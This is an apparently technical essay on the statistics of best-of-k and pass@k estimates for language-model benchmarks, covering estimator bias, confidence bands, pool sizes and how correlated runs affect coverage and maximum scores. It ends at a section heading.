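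That result covers only k = B, where it shows that ranking models by their single highest score is less stable than ranking them by an average that includes the runners-up. When k is much smaller than B, the three estimates are close together and the choice between them matters less. The size of the string estimator's bias also depends on how much a model's scores vary. With 30 normally distributed runs and k = 30, the bias is about a fifth of a standard deviation, so a model with a standard deviation of 7 points loses 1.4 points and one with a standard deviation of 2 loses 0.4. This is a problem for best-case claims, because the estimator penalises the more variable model most, and that model benefits most from repeated runs.

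Which runs are in the pool can matter more than which estimator is used. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) compared two other text classifiers using 25 training runs of each. The string estimator put the second classifier ahead after 20 runs, and the subset estimator put it ahead after 13. On another sample of 25 runs, both estimators put the first classifier ahead throughout.

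### A spread that has to reach zero

Suppose an evaluator has 20 benchmark runs, of which 19 scored 40% and one scored 60%. A random subset of k runs contains the high run with probability k/20. The subset's maximum is 60% if it contains the high run and 40% otherwise, so the average maximum is (40 + k)%, with a standard deviation of 20 × √[(k/20) × (1 − k/20)] percentage points. The table also shows the results of drawing the k runs with replacement.

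| k | Average, without replacement | Spread, without replacement | Average, with replacement | Spread, with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 4.4 | 41.0 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 45 | 8.7 | 44.5 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 50 | 10.0 | 48.0 | 9.8 |
| 15 | 55 | 8.7 | 50.7 | 10.0 |
| 19 | 59 | 4.4 | 52.5 | 9.7 |
| 20 | 60 | 0 | 52.8 | 9.6 |
| 100 | – | – | 59.9 | 1.5 |

Without replacement, the spread rises to 10 points at k = 10, falls back to 4.4 at k = 19 and reaches zero at k = 20. It would be zero at k = 20 for any pool of 20 runs, because only one subset of that size exists. On a chart, the shrinking spread would make the curve's final value of 60 look more certain than it is.

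One high score in 20 runs leaves the true rate of high scores very uncertain, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.13% to 25%. Even if 40 and 60 are the only possible scores, rates in that interval give an expected best of 20 anywhere from 40.5 to 59.9. If the true rate is 5%, the best of 20 fresh runs has a standard deviation of 9.6 points.

The narrowing starts well before k = B. In any pool with a single highest run, a random subset of k runs contains that run with probability k/B, so 90% of the subsets of 18 runs from a pool of 20 have the same maximum. This happens even with exponential scores, for which the true spread of the maximum doesn't shrink as k grows.

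Drawing a fresh pool and then a random subset of k runs from it is the same as drawing k fresh runs. The variance of the best of k fresh runs is therefore the sum of the variance of the maximum across subsets of the same pool, averaged over pools, and the variance of the max@k estimate from one pool to another. The band shows only the first part, but the evaluator needs the second to know how far off her estimate might be. As k approaches B, the first part falls to zero and the second grows to account for all of the variance.

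To estimate how much the best of k runs varies, she can divide the pool into batches of k runs that share no runs. Their maxima are independent, so the variance between them is an unbiased estimate of the true variance. This takes at least 2k runs, and two batches give a very rough estimate. Whichever way she halves the example pool, one half has a best score of 60 and the other 40. A pool of 100 runs would give her ten batches of ten.

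### Why replacement is not a cure

Drawing with replacement keeps the spread from being forced to zero at k = B. In the example, the spread at k = 20 is 9.6 points, which matches the true spread if the model's real rate of high scores happens to be 5%. But no resample can contain a score above 60, because the pool doesn't have one.

The problem gets worse as k grows. In the last row of the table, the estimated best of 100 runs is 59.9, with a spread of 1.5 points, although the evaluator has made only 20 runs. If the model also scores 80 in 1% of runs, the best of 100 fresh runs would reach 80 in 63% of cases, but a pool of 20 would probably contain no such run.

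A more careful evaluator might use the bootstrap, a standard method for estimating uncertainty. She would draw a new pool of B runs with replacement from the original pool, calculate max@k from it, repeat this thousands of times, and take the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. Lourie and colleagues tested this method on pools of 50 simulated runs for which they knew the true value. For small k, the intervals contained that value almost as often as they should, but as k increased, they contained it far less often. Tang and colleagues had reported the same problem in 2020.

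An evaluator with a pool of B runs might use the bootstrap to estimate the median best of B runs, which is the score that the best of B fresh runs has an even chance of beating. The pool's highest score has a 50% chance of falling below that median. When it does, the whole bootstrap interval is too low, because no resample can exceed the pool's highest score. An interval labelled 95% can therefore contain the true median at most half the time. For the median best of 2B runs, estimated from the same pool, the limit is 29%.

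### Confidence bands from ranks

Lourie and colleagues replace the bootstrap with a method based on order statistics, which are the scores sorted by rank. A run's true percentile is its position in F(x), the unknown distribution of a single run's score. If scores are continuous and runs are independent, the true percentile of the i-th lowest run in a pool of B follows a beta distribution with parameters i and B + 1 − i, whatever the shape of F(x). The evaluator can therefore put a confidence interval around the true percentile of every run in her pool, then widen the intervals until they all hold at once at her chosen confidence level.

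Together, those intervals form a band around F. Raising both edges to the power k gives a band for the distribution of the best of k. She can then read off the range of scores where that distribution could cross 50%, which is a confidence interval for the median best of k.

The upper end of the interval matters most for a ceiling claim, and the calculation behind the 59-run rule gives a simplified version of it. The median best of k runs is the score x at which F(x)ᵏ = 0.5, so it lies at the 0.5^(1/k) quantile of single runs (the 93.3rd percentile for k = 10). All B runs in the pool fall below that score with probability 0.5^(B/k), so the highest score in the pool is an upper limit for the median best of k with confidence 1 − 0.5^(B/k).

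With the pool of 20 runs, the evaluator can be 97% confident that the median best of four is no higher than 60. Her confidence drops to 75% for the best of ten and 50% for the best of 20. To be 95% confident about the best of k, she needs a pool 4.3 times as large as k.

The full method needs more runs because its bands hold for every k at the same time. Lourie and colleagues needed about 6.25 × k runs to get an informative upper limit for the best of k at 80% confidence. They measured this on one language model and one dataset, but the point at which the upper limit stops being informative depends only on ranks, so the ratio should be similar for other continuous scores. By that rule, 20 runs are enough for the best of three, while the best of ten needs 63. With fewer runs, the upper limit becomes the highest score the benchmark allows, or infinity if there is no maximum, whereas a narrow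 band around the pool's best run would understate the uncertainty.

To check the method, the researchers fitted smooth distributions to 1,024 training runs of each of two language models and simulated new pools from those distributions. The bands contained the true curve at the rate given by their stated confidence level.

The researchers prefer the median to the mean because a very rare, very high score can raise the mean by any amount without appearing in the pool. If scores have no upper limit, no method of this kind can put an upper bound on the mean. A benchmark scored from 0 to 100 has a limit, but the bands for the mean are still wider than those for the median.

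For comparing two models, Lourie and colleagues tentatively suggest calling the evidence strong if the bands don't overlap over a substantial part of the curve. They call it fair if the bands overlap but each excludes the other model's estimate, and weak if only one does.

The exact guarantee requires continuous scores, but benchmark scores are usually discrete. For discrete scores, the researchers recommend bands based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which are still valid but may be wider than necessary. Those bands have the same width at every percentile, so they are especially loose near the top of the distribution, which determines the best of k. When the researchers wrote, it was not known whether the tighter bands are also valid for discrete scores.

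### How large a pool for a given k

One published rule of thumb requires far fewer runs. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* that a pool of 2k to 4k runs gives a sufficiently stable estimate of pass@k. They mention this in passing in an appendix to the paper, which is about diffusion language models, and base it on a worst-case calculation of the error in a benchmark's average. For pass@32 estimated from 128 runs per problem, the 95% margin of error is at most 1.4 points on a benchmark of 974 problems and 7.9 points on one of 30.

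Averaging over many problems makes those margins small. For a single problem, the same calculation gives a margin of about 43 points with a pool of 4k and about 64 points with a pool of 2k. The rule is reasonable for a score averaged over hundreds of tasks, but not for a claim about whether a model can do one task.

Milletarì and Kundu give an exact formula for the variance of pass@k on one task, which lets an evaluator check any pool size. It follows from comparing pairs of subsets. Two random subsets of k runs may share r runs, in which case they contain 2k − r different runs between them, and all of those fail with probability (1 − p)^(2k−r). Two subsets with no runs in common would both fail completely with probability (1 − p)^(2k). The variance is the difference between those two probabilities, averaged over the possible overlaps:

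Var = Σ [C(k, r) × C(B − k, k − r) / C(B, k)] × [(1 − p)^(2k−r) − (1 − p)^(2k)]

The sum is over r from 1 to k, and the first bracket is the chance that two random subsets share exactly r runs. The table uses this formula for a model that solves a task 5% of the time, so its true pass@10 is 40%. The last column uses the rank calculation from the previous section.

| Pool size | Standard error of pass@10, one task | Standard error, average of 100 such tasks | Confidence that the pool's best score is at least the median best of ten |
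|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (k) | 49 points | 4.9 points | 50% |
| 20 (2k) | 32 points | 3.2 points | 75% |
| 40 (4k) | 22 points | 2.2 points | 94% |
| 100 (10k) | 14 points | 1.4 points | 99.9% |

*MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler approximation for the variance, k² × (1 − p)^(2(k−1)) × p(1 − p) / B. It works well when the pool is much larger than k. For the pool of 20 in the table, it gives a standard error of 31 points, close to the exact 32. When k = B, it can be badly wrong. If a model succeeds 20% of the time and the evaluator estimates pass@20 from 20 runs, the approximation gives a standard error of 2.6 points, but the exact figure is 10.7.

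Wang and colleagues' formula shows that pass@k is more stable than the result of a single attempt only for some tasks and pools, although they present it as the more stable measure. On a task with a 5% success rate, a single attempt has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, which is less than the error of pass@10 estimated from 20 runs. Pass@10 becomes more stable than a single attempt only when the pool has more than about 40 runs.

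The evaluator doesn't know p, so she has to use the observed success rate in its place. If every run failed, that rate is zero and, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, so is the estimated error. She can instead calculate pass@k from the upper confidence bound on the success rate. After B straight failures, the 95% upper bound on pass@k is 1 − 0.05^(k/B). With 20 failures in 20 runs, the estimate of pass@10 is zero, but the upper bound is 78%. With 100 failures in 100 runs, the bound is still 26%.

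Fang and colleagues expect their real errors to be below the worst case, partly because the success rate on hard problems is often exactly zero. But their largest pools had 128 runs, and a model that fails all 128 on a problem could still have a pass@32 of up to 53%, which weakens this part of the case for the 2k-to-4k rule.

Extra runs also can't make up for having too few tasks. The errors above apply to a fixed benchmark. To generalise to similar tasks, an evaluator also has to allow for chance in which tasks the benchmark includes. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulation of a benchmark with 20 tasks and 20 runs on each, the average pass rate had a standard error of 7.3 points as an estimate for the wider set of tasks. Treating the 400 runs as if each came from a different task gave a standard error of 2.5 points.

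All of these formulas and bands assume that the runs on a task are independent, which drawing subsets from a single pool can't test.

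## What correlation between runs does to the maximum

All the runs in a pool may share a server or a badly worded prompt. To work out how such a shared cause affects the best score, an evaluator needs a model of correlated runs.

### Drawing a success rate

The standard model first draws a success rate θ at random from a distribution with mean s. Each run then succeeds with probability θ, independently of the others. In the earlier server example, θ is 90% if a batch runs on a server with enough memory and 10% if it doesn't, and s is 50%.

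*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) justifies this model with a theorem Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. Runs are exchangeable if the probability of a sequence of results depends only on the number of successes, not on their order. The theorem states that an exchangeable sequence of passes and failures that could go on forever behaves exactly as if someone had drawn the success rate θ first and then made independent runs at that rate. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that reads files left by its earlier attempts, because the order of those runs matters.

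Two runs in the same batch have only θ in common, so their covariance is the variance of θ. A single result has variance s(1 − s), which gives the correlation:

ρ = Var(θ) / [s(1 − s)]

For the servers this gives 0.64, the ICC calculated earlier. A variance can't be negative, so in this model ρ can't be either.

ρ depends on what the evaluator varies. If she fixes both the task and the server, θ is a constant and ρ is zero. Bay and Yearick show that when both vary, the two sources of correlation combine as ρ = ρ_b + (1 − ρ_b)ρ_w, where ρ_b comes from the spread in difficulty across tasks and ρ_w from dependence between runs on the same task. A pooled correlation of 0.55 can therefore come from a ρ_b of 0.5 and a ρ_w of 0.1, or from a ρ_b of 0.55 and a ρ_w of zero.

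### What the effective number measures

Let K be the number of successes in n runs. Its variance is the sum of n variances, each s(1 − s), and n(n − 1) covariances, each ρs(1 − s):

Var(K) = n × s(1 − s) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Survey statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. They need it because people in the same household tend to give similar answers. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective number of runs:

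n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.3, the average of ten runs is as precise as the average of 2.7 independent runs, and the average of 100 runs is as precise as that of 3.3. As the number of runs grows, the equivalent number of independent runs approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. When ρ is 0.1, this limit is ten. Bay and Yearick calculate that the tenth run then adds about a quarter of an independent run, and the hundredth adds less than a hundredth.

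The limit exists because the average of many runs converges on θ, but the evaluator wants to know s. For example, a thousand runs on one server give a precise estimate for that server but no information about the others.

The formula is exact even when the correlation differs between pairs of runs, provided ρ is the average correlation over all pairs. But it applies only to averages. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same expression for several lines of reasoning from one model, where the effective number is also the number of independent draws whose mean would have the same variance.

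Even for averages, the evaluator has to use the right ρ. Bay and Yearick give the example of a benchmark with a difficulty correlation of about 0.5 and 256 samples per problem. They calculate that each problem's samples are worth about two independent observations, so a confidence interval that treats all 256 as independent is about eleven times too narrow. That is correct for estimating performance on a wider population of problems, but differences in difficulty add no error to the score on this particular benchmark. With M tasks and n independent runs on each, the variance of the benchmark average is s(1 − s)(1 − ρ_b)/(Mn), so a ρ_b of 0.5 halves the variance compared with a benchmark on which every task has the same success rate.

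### Coverage falls below the independent curve

For a given θ, all n runs fail with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. Averaging over θ gives the coverage:

pass@n = 1 − E[(1 − θ)ⁿ]

Suppose the success rate θ is equally likely to be 0 or 20%. Ten runs all fail 100% of the time in the first case and 11% of the time in the second, which averages to 55%. If θ were always 10%, they would all fail 35% of the time. The mean success rate is 10% either way, but the variation in θ lowers coverage, the chance that at least one run succeeds, from 65% to 45%.

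The same thing happens with any distribution of θ. For two or more runs, (1 − θ)ⁿ is a convex function of θ (its graph curves upwards). By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. The chance that every run fails is therefore at least (1 − s)ⁿ, so coverage is at most 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. Coverage equals this limit only if θ never varies. Bay and Yearick add that spreading θ out further around the same mean can only widen the gap.

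How quickly coverage rises depends on how much of the distribution of θ lies close to zero. A common choice for θ is the beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α = s(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − s)(1 − ρ)/ρ. With a mean of s = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, α is 0.23 and β is 2.1.

Each failure is then evidence that θ is low. After i failures in a row, the next run succeeds with probability α/(α + β + i). That is 10% for the first run, 1.9% after ten failures and 0.23% after 100, whereas with independent runs it would stay at 10%. The miss rate, the chance that all n runs fail, is the product of the failure probabilities. For large n it shrinks as a power law, in proportion to n^(−α), which is much slower than the exponential (1 − s)ⁿ for independent runs.

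With independent runs at a 10% success rate, about seven more runs halve the miss rate. In this beta model, halving it requires multiplying the total number of runs by about 20. Reaching 95% coverage takes 29 independent runs but about 650,000 correlated ones. The figures for correlated runs depend on the beta distribution's shape near zero, and testing whether real models match that shape requires very large sampling experiments.

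Coverage in the beta model approaches 100% as the number of runs grows, because θ is never exactly zero. But if a share π₀ of tasks has θ = 0, coverage can't rise above 1 − π₀ however many runs the evaluator makes. For example, θ could be 37% for about 27% of tasks and zero for the rest. The mean is still 0.1 and ρ is still 0.3, but coverage is 26.8% after ten runs and can never exceed 27.03%.

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) proves that no finite number of runs can establish that θ is exactly zero, by replacing the zero with a tiny positive rate. If the impossible tasks in the example instead had a success rate of 1 in 100,000, 100 runs on a randomly chosen task would have at most a 0.07% chance of giving a different result, but the eventual coverage would be 100% rather than 27%. A coverage curve that has flattened out is therefore good evidence about coverage within the range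 of runs tested, but only weak evidence about what more runs would achieve.

### Why the effective number gives the wrong coverage

Putting the effective number of runs into the formula for independent runs is not generally valid. Ten runs with a ρ of 0.3 have an effective number of 2.7, so with a mean success rate of 0.1, this method would give 1 − 0.9^2.7, or 25%.

In *UpSkill*, Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the effective number this way to explain why similar answers hurt pass@k, though they call the adjustment "crude". *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* shows that it isn't a valid approximation in general by constructing two models with the same mean and correlation but different coverage. The table shows that construction for a mean of 0.1 and a ρ of 0.3.

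| Runs | Independent | Beta mixture | 27% of tasks at 37%, the rest at zero | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 36% | 27% | 25% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 61% | 27% | 29% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 77% | 27% | 30% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 27% | 30% |

The shortcut can be too low or too high, so it can't serve as a cautious lower estimate. After ten runs it is too low for both mixtures. With unlimited runs it levels off at 29.6%, which is far too low for the beta mixture and slightly too high for the mixture with impossible tasks.

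It fails because the variance of an average depends only on how pairs of runs behave, while the chance that ten runs all fail depends on all ten jointly. Pairwise behavior still puts limits on that chance. In the example, ten runs have one success on average, and the square of the number of successes averages 4.33. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the chance of at least one success is no less than the squared mean divided by the mean square, which is 1/4.33, or 23%. Convexity gives an upper limit of 65%. With unlimited runs, coverage could be anywhere from 27% to 100%. Publishing only an average and an ICC therefore leaves coverage largely undetermined.

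She can avoid the problem by recording the results for each task and using the pass@k estimator, which counts subsets. It is still right on average when runs are exchangeable, because any k of them have the same joint distribution as any other k. But it estimates the coverage of k runs that share a condition in the same way as the runs in her pool. If all the runs on a task came from one server, the estimate doesn't apply to k runs on k different servers.

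### The best of correlated scores

For graded scores, a simple model adds a shared component to each run's own variation:

score = μ + σ × [√ρ × Z₀ + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ]

Here μ is the mean score, σ is the standard deviation of a single run's score, Z₀ is a standard normal number shared by all runs, and Zᵢ is another drawn separately for each run. Any two scores have correlation ρ. *Mirror and knockoff+ thresholds under dependence* (2026) uses the same decomposition and points out that the scores become independent once Z₀ is fixed.

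Z₀ raises or lowers every run by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which run is best. The best score is therefore

μ + σ√ρ × Z₀ + σ√(1 − ρ) × (the largest Zᵢ)

Z₀ averages zero, so it disappears from the expected maximum, as *Stochastic Domination of Gaussian Maxima* (2026) also observes. The best score's expected gain over the mean is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be for independent runs. The variance of the best score has two parts, ρσ² from the shared component and (1 − ρ)σ² times the variance of the largest Zᵢ. More runs can shrink only the second part, so the variance can't fall below ρσ². Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to derive the moments of every ranked score from those for independent runs.

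The next table shows these quantities for a benchmark on which a single run has a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Runs | Expected gain, ρ = 0 | Spread of the best, ρ = 0 | Expected gain, ρ = 0.3 | Spread of the best, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.7 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 0 | no limit | 1.6 |

As with coverage, the effective number of runs is not useful here, because no single number of independent runs reproduces both the expected value and the variance of the best score. For example, ten runs with a ρ of 0.3 have about the same expected best score as six independent runs, but the variance of their best score is closest to that of three.

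A small correlation affects the average far more than the maximum. *Mirror and knockoff+ thresholds under dependence* warns that a pairwise correlation of 0.01 doesn't guarantee weak dependence overall when many scores share a factor. At that correlation, the average of 1,000 runs is only as precise as the average of 91 independent runs. But the expected gain from taking the best of the 1,000 falls by only 0.5%, and the standard deviation of the best score rises by about 4%.

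The √(1 − ρ) factor is specific to normal scores, but the direction of the effect is more general. If runs are independent once a condition θ is fixed, and each then scores x or less with probability F_θ(x), the best of n runs sharing a condition scores x or less with probability E[F_θ(x)ⁿ]. By the same convexity argument as for coverage, this is at least F(x)ⁿ, the probability for fully independent runs. Sharing a condition therefore makes a low best score at least as likely at every threshold.

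Outside that model, knowing the correlation between scores can tell you very little about their maximum. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, prove that ten scores with pairwise correlations of exactly zero can have an expected best 2.85 standard deviations above the mean. For ten independent scores from one distribution, the expected best can't exceed 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, and it is 1.54 if the distribution is normal. In the extreme case, one randomly chosen score in each batch is far above the rest, and a random shift common to all ten cancels the negative correlation this would otherwise cause.

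Correlation can also make a best score more trustworthy. Viakhirev and colleagues compared eight configurations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The highest score overstated the best configuration's true accuracy by an average of 3.1 points when all eight answered the same 64 questions, and by 18.9 points when each answered its own eight questions.

Much of that difference comes from asking each configuration more questions. With 64 questions instead of eight, the noise in a score is smaller by a factor of √8, or 2.8. The expected maximum of the noise fell by a factor of 4.7, so using the same questions for every configuration accounts for a further factor of about 1.7. An unusually hard set of shared questions lowers all eight scores, so it doesn't make one configuration look better than the others. An evaluator who reports the best of several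 prompts or scaffolds should therefore test them all on the same tasks.

### What one session can't show

Suppose the evaluator collects 1,000 runs in one session, with the table's 3-point standard deviation and ρ of 0.3. All the runs share one value of Z₀, so every subset she draws shares it too. Dividing the pool into 100 separate batches of ten, the remedy for overlapping subsets, doesn't remove this problem. The best scores of those batches have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which understates the 2.2 points she would get if she ran each batch in a new session.

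Her estimate of the expected best of ten is also off by the amount that session's Z₀ contributed, typically about 1.6 points in either direction. More runs in the same session won't reduce this error. No test of the pool will detect it, because the runs are independent given Z₀. Rank-based confidence bands can likewise be valid for the session's distribution of scores and still miss the distribution across sessions.

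The same effect is starker in a pass-or-fail task. After 59 failures in one session, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the success rate in that session was below 5%. But if half of all sessions run on servers with too little memory for the model to succeed, and hers was one of them, she has learned nothing about the success rate in the other half.

### Dividing 60 runs among conditions

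Suppose the evaluator doesn't know which prompt wording suits the model. With one wording in five, the model has a 30% chance of success on each run, and with the others it always fails. She can make 60 runs in total and picks wordings at random. If she makes r runs under each of m wordings, the chance of at least one success is 1 − [0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7ʳ]ᵐ.

| Conditions | Runs in each | Chance of at least one success | 95% upper bound on the share of good conditions if all 60 runs fail |
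|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 20% | 95% |
| 4 | 15 | 59% | 53% |
| 12 | 5 | 89% | 27% |
| 60 | 1 | 98% | 16% |

If all 60 runs use the same wording, the chance of at least one success can't exceed 20%, which is the chance of having picked a good wording. With a good wording, the first nine runs already have a 96% chance of producing a success, so the other 51 add almost nothing.

The last column shows what she could claim about how common good wordings are if she saw no successes, taking as known that a good wording succeeds 30% of the time. Sixty failures under one wording are consistent with almost any proportion of good wordings.

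For a fixed total of N runs, spreading them over more randomly drawn conditions never lowers the chance of at least one success. With r runs per condition, the chance of missing is E[(1 − θ)ʳ]^(N/r), where θ is the success rate under a given condition. This is the N-th power of a power mean (the r-th root of the average r-th power), which never decreases as r rises. One run per condition therefore gives the best chance of a success, provided that new conditions require no extra resources.

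If setting up a condition uses as much of the budget as five runs, the best split between conditions and runs per condition changes. A budget equivalent to 60 runs then covers ten conditions with one run each, which have a 46% chance of a success. Six conditions with five runs each have a 66% chance, and four with ten runs each have a 58% chance.

If there are only five wordings and the evaluator can list them, giving each one 12 runs is better than picking wordings at random. The good wording is then guaranteed 12 runs, and the chance of a success is 98.6%, slightly higher than with 60 random draws.

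Shah and colleagues did something similar by training models to answer differently depending on a strategy number in the prompt, then making one attempt per number. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, pass@k rose by about 3% on average for Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, but fell for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The training changed the models as well as how varied their attempts were, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of more varied runs.

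A ceiling claim about one stated prompt needs no adjustment for correlation between runs, and all 60 runs should go to that prompt. Correlation becomes a problem when an evaluator tests one prompt and then makes a claim about prompts in general.

### Correlation at a threshold

Many best-case claims about graded scores concern a threshold, such as the score that 95% of runs stay below. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, studies how much clustering reduces the precision of such a cutoff. He estimates the cutoff from a sample and asks how much the share of the population below it would vary from one sample to another. If p is the target share and the observations come in independent groups of m, clustering multiplies the variance of that share by approximately

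1 + (m − 1) × ρ_I(p)

This has the same form as the ordinary design effect but uses a different correlation, ρ_I(p), which measures whether two observations from one group tend to fall on the same side of the true cutoff. Because ρ_I(p) can change with the cutoff, a dataset has no single effective sample size.

Noonan showed this on 14,041 sentences from 946 documents, using the scores of a program that finds names in text. He repeatedly drew samples of about 1,000 sentences, either one sentence at a time or in whole documents. The samples drawn one sentence at a time were each worth about 1,000 independent observations at every cutoff. Samples of whole documents were worth far fewer, and the number depended on the cutoff.

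| Cutoff | Correlation at the cutoff | Effective sample size, whole documents |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.135 | 217 |
| 80th percentile | 0.083 | 326 |
| 90th percentile | 0.037 | 485 |
| 95th percentile | 0.027 | 621 |

The same pattern appears in his calculations for normal scores. For 200 scores in 50 groups of four, with a correlation of 0.6 within each group, the effective sample size is 102 at the 90th percentile, 110 at the 95th and 130 at the 99th. The ordinary design effect, which is correct for the average, gives 71. With normal scores, a shared component makes two runs similar overall but rarely makes both extreme, so ρ_I(p) falls towards zero in the upper tail.

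The tail can still be hard to measure with a larger effective sample size. Only about 31 of 621 independent observations would lie above the 95th percentile, and Noonan warns that the relative error of a rare-event estimate can still be large.

The correlation does not fade in the tail for every distribution. If a shared condition causes the exceptional scores, as when one prompt makes a model try a much better method, high scores occur together and ρ_I(p) stays high. This can be completely invisible in the ordinary correlation. Noonan constructs pairs of scores that are identical half the time and mirror images around the middle the other half. Their correlation is zero, but at the 90th percentile ρ_I is 4/9, which raises the variance by 44%. He found a milder case in a question-answering dataset, where scores for questions on the same paragraph had an estimated correlation of −0.003 overall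 and 0.064 at the 90th percentile.

The 59-run rule gives a 95% chance of reaching the top 5% of scores when runs are independent, but positive correlation between runs lowers that chance. For 60 runs with normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.3 between runs in the same condition, the chance that none reaches the top 5% is 4.6% if each run has its own condition, 7.6% with 12 conditions of five runs, and 33% if all 60 share one condition.

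Using Noonan's effective size in the rule doesn't make it accurate. For the 12 conditions of five runs, the effective size is about 43, and 43 independent runs would miss the top 5% about 11% of the time, whereas the true rate is 7.6%. Noonan cautions that a formula for independent samples doesn't automatically give a valid guarantee when used with an estimated effective size, and his variance formula is an approximation for large numbers of groups.

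An evaluator can get the guarantee without estimating correlation by drawing 59 conditions independently and making one run in each. Those 59 runs are enough to satisfy the rule, and further runs in the same conditions can raise the best score but not lower it.

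## Measured correlation between runs of one model

Two runs of a model on the same randomly chosen task usually give results that agree, and four studies measured how strongly. Zhou and colleagues used programming problems, *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* used research questions for AI agents, and Bay and Yearick analysed logs of mathematics answers. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had models grade answers to reasoning questions. The last column of the table gives 1/ICC, the upper limit on the effective number of runs per task when estimating an average over similar tasks.

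| Study | Models and tasks | Runs per task | ICC | Upper limit on effective runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 16 models, 99 programming problems | 5 | 0.59–0.95 | 1.1–1.7 |
| Zhang and Martinez | 7 models, 150 answers to grade | 10 | 0.50–0.93 | 1.1–2.0 |
| *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* | 2 agents, three levels of GAIA | 64 | 0.30–0.77 | 1.3–3.3 |
| *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* | 8 set-ups, 50 FRAMES questions | 64 | 0.50–0.74 | 1.4–2.0 |
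| Bay and Yearick | 2 models, two sets of mathematics problems | up to 10,000 | 0.41–0.61 | 1.6–2.5 |
| Bay and Yearick | 1 small model, 500 mathematics problems | 256 in each of 5 sessions | 0.40 | 2.5 |

Correlations this high would undermine most best-case claims if they came from dependence between runs on the same task. The evidence suggests they come mostly from some tasks being harder than others. An evaluator can tell the two apart by comparing separate sessions, but only the last study in the table did so.

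### What the high correlations contain

Zhou and colleagues ran the problems under two prompts at a temperature of 0.3. A model usually passed all five runs on a problem or failed all five, so even unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval for the average score by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model with the lowest intraclass correlation (ICC).

That interval is for performance on similar problems. Treating all 495 runs under one prompt as independent gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for similar problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for the average on these 99 problems alone.

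Zhou and colleagues also looked for two signs of dependence between runs on the same problem. They numbered the five requests for each problem, and pass rates differed by at most 1.4 percentage points between numbers. On problems with mixed results, runs with neighbouring numbers agreed 49.7% of the time, slightly less often than other pairs (51.9%), whereas positive dependence would make neighbours agree more often. However, the numbers don't show the order in which the provider processed the requests. Neither check could detect a gradual change in the service during a job or a cause that affected all five runs equally.

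In the grading study, Zhang and Martinez report that repeated ratings are not independent, but this is not necessarily stronger evidence of dependence. They collected 52,500 judgments on two sets of answers, ten per answer under each of three prompts, at a temperature of 0.7. They computed the intraclass correlation (ICC) separately for correct and incorrect answers so that the difference between the two groups would not inflate it. But answers within a group still differ in difficulty. A grader accepts some wrong answers nearly every time and others almost never, which produces a high ICC even if each rating is an independent draw.

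Zhang and Martinez reject the assumption that ratings of an answer are independent given only whether the answer is correct. In their replacement statistical model, each answer has its own acceptance rate and its ratings are independent given that rate, so the correlation comes from differences between answers. The AI models' own ratings of each answer's difficulty explained at most 35% of the excess variation.

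This correlation matters when an evaluator wants to verify a surprising success. Zhang and Martinez simulated a grader that wrongly accepts 15% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. A single rating was right about 86% of the time. A majority vote of ten ratings was right 99.6% of the time when the intraclass correlation (ICC) was zero, but only 88.5% of the time when it was 0.5. At an ICC of 0.9, the vote was no better than a single rating. Asking the same AI grader ten times is therefore a poor way to verify a success, and a human check or a different kind of test would add more.

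### A low ICC can hide consistent failure

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* ran OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each of 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions may require browsing, calculation and other tools. It also tested eight set-ups on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires facts from several documents. The lowest ICC, 0.30, was for GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest level. The paper interprets this as a sign that the agent behaved inconsistently and that single-run results at that level are unreliable.

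The published variances suggest instead that the ICC fell because the variance between questions shrank even more than the variance between runs. The average variance between runs on the same question was about 0.078 on the easiest level and 0.044 on the hardest, so GPT-4o's results were more consistent on the hardest questions. It answered correctly in only 6.6% of runs on those questions, and its success rates differed little between them.

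An ICC therefore describes a model and a set of tasks together. If an evaluator takes a set of hard tasks and adds trivial ones that the model always solves, the ICC will usually rise, although the model's behaviour on the hard ones hasn't changed. A low ICC on hard tasks doesn't mean the model is close to solving them.

The study also can't rule out shared causes. The agents searched the live web, and any run that took longer than 120 seconds counted as a failure. A slow search service could have made several runs fail together, but the study reports no comparison of runs from different times.

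### Comparing separate sessions

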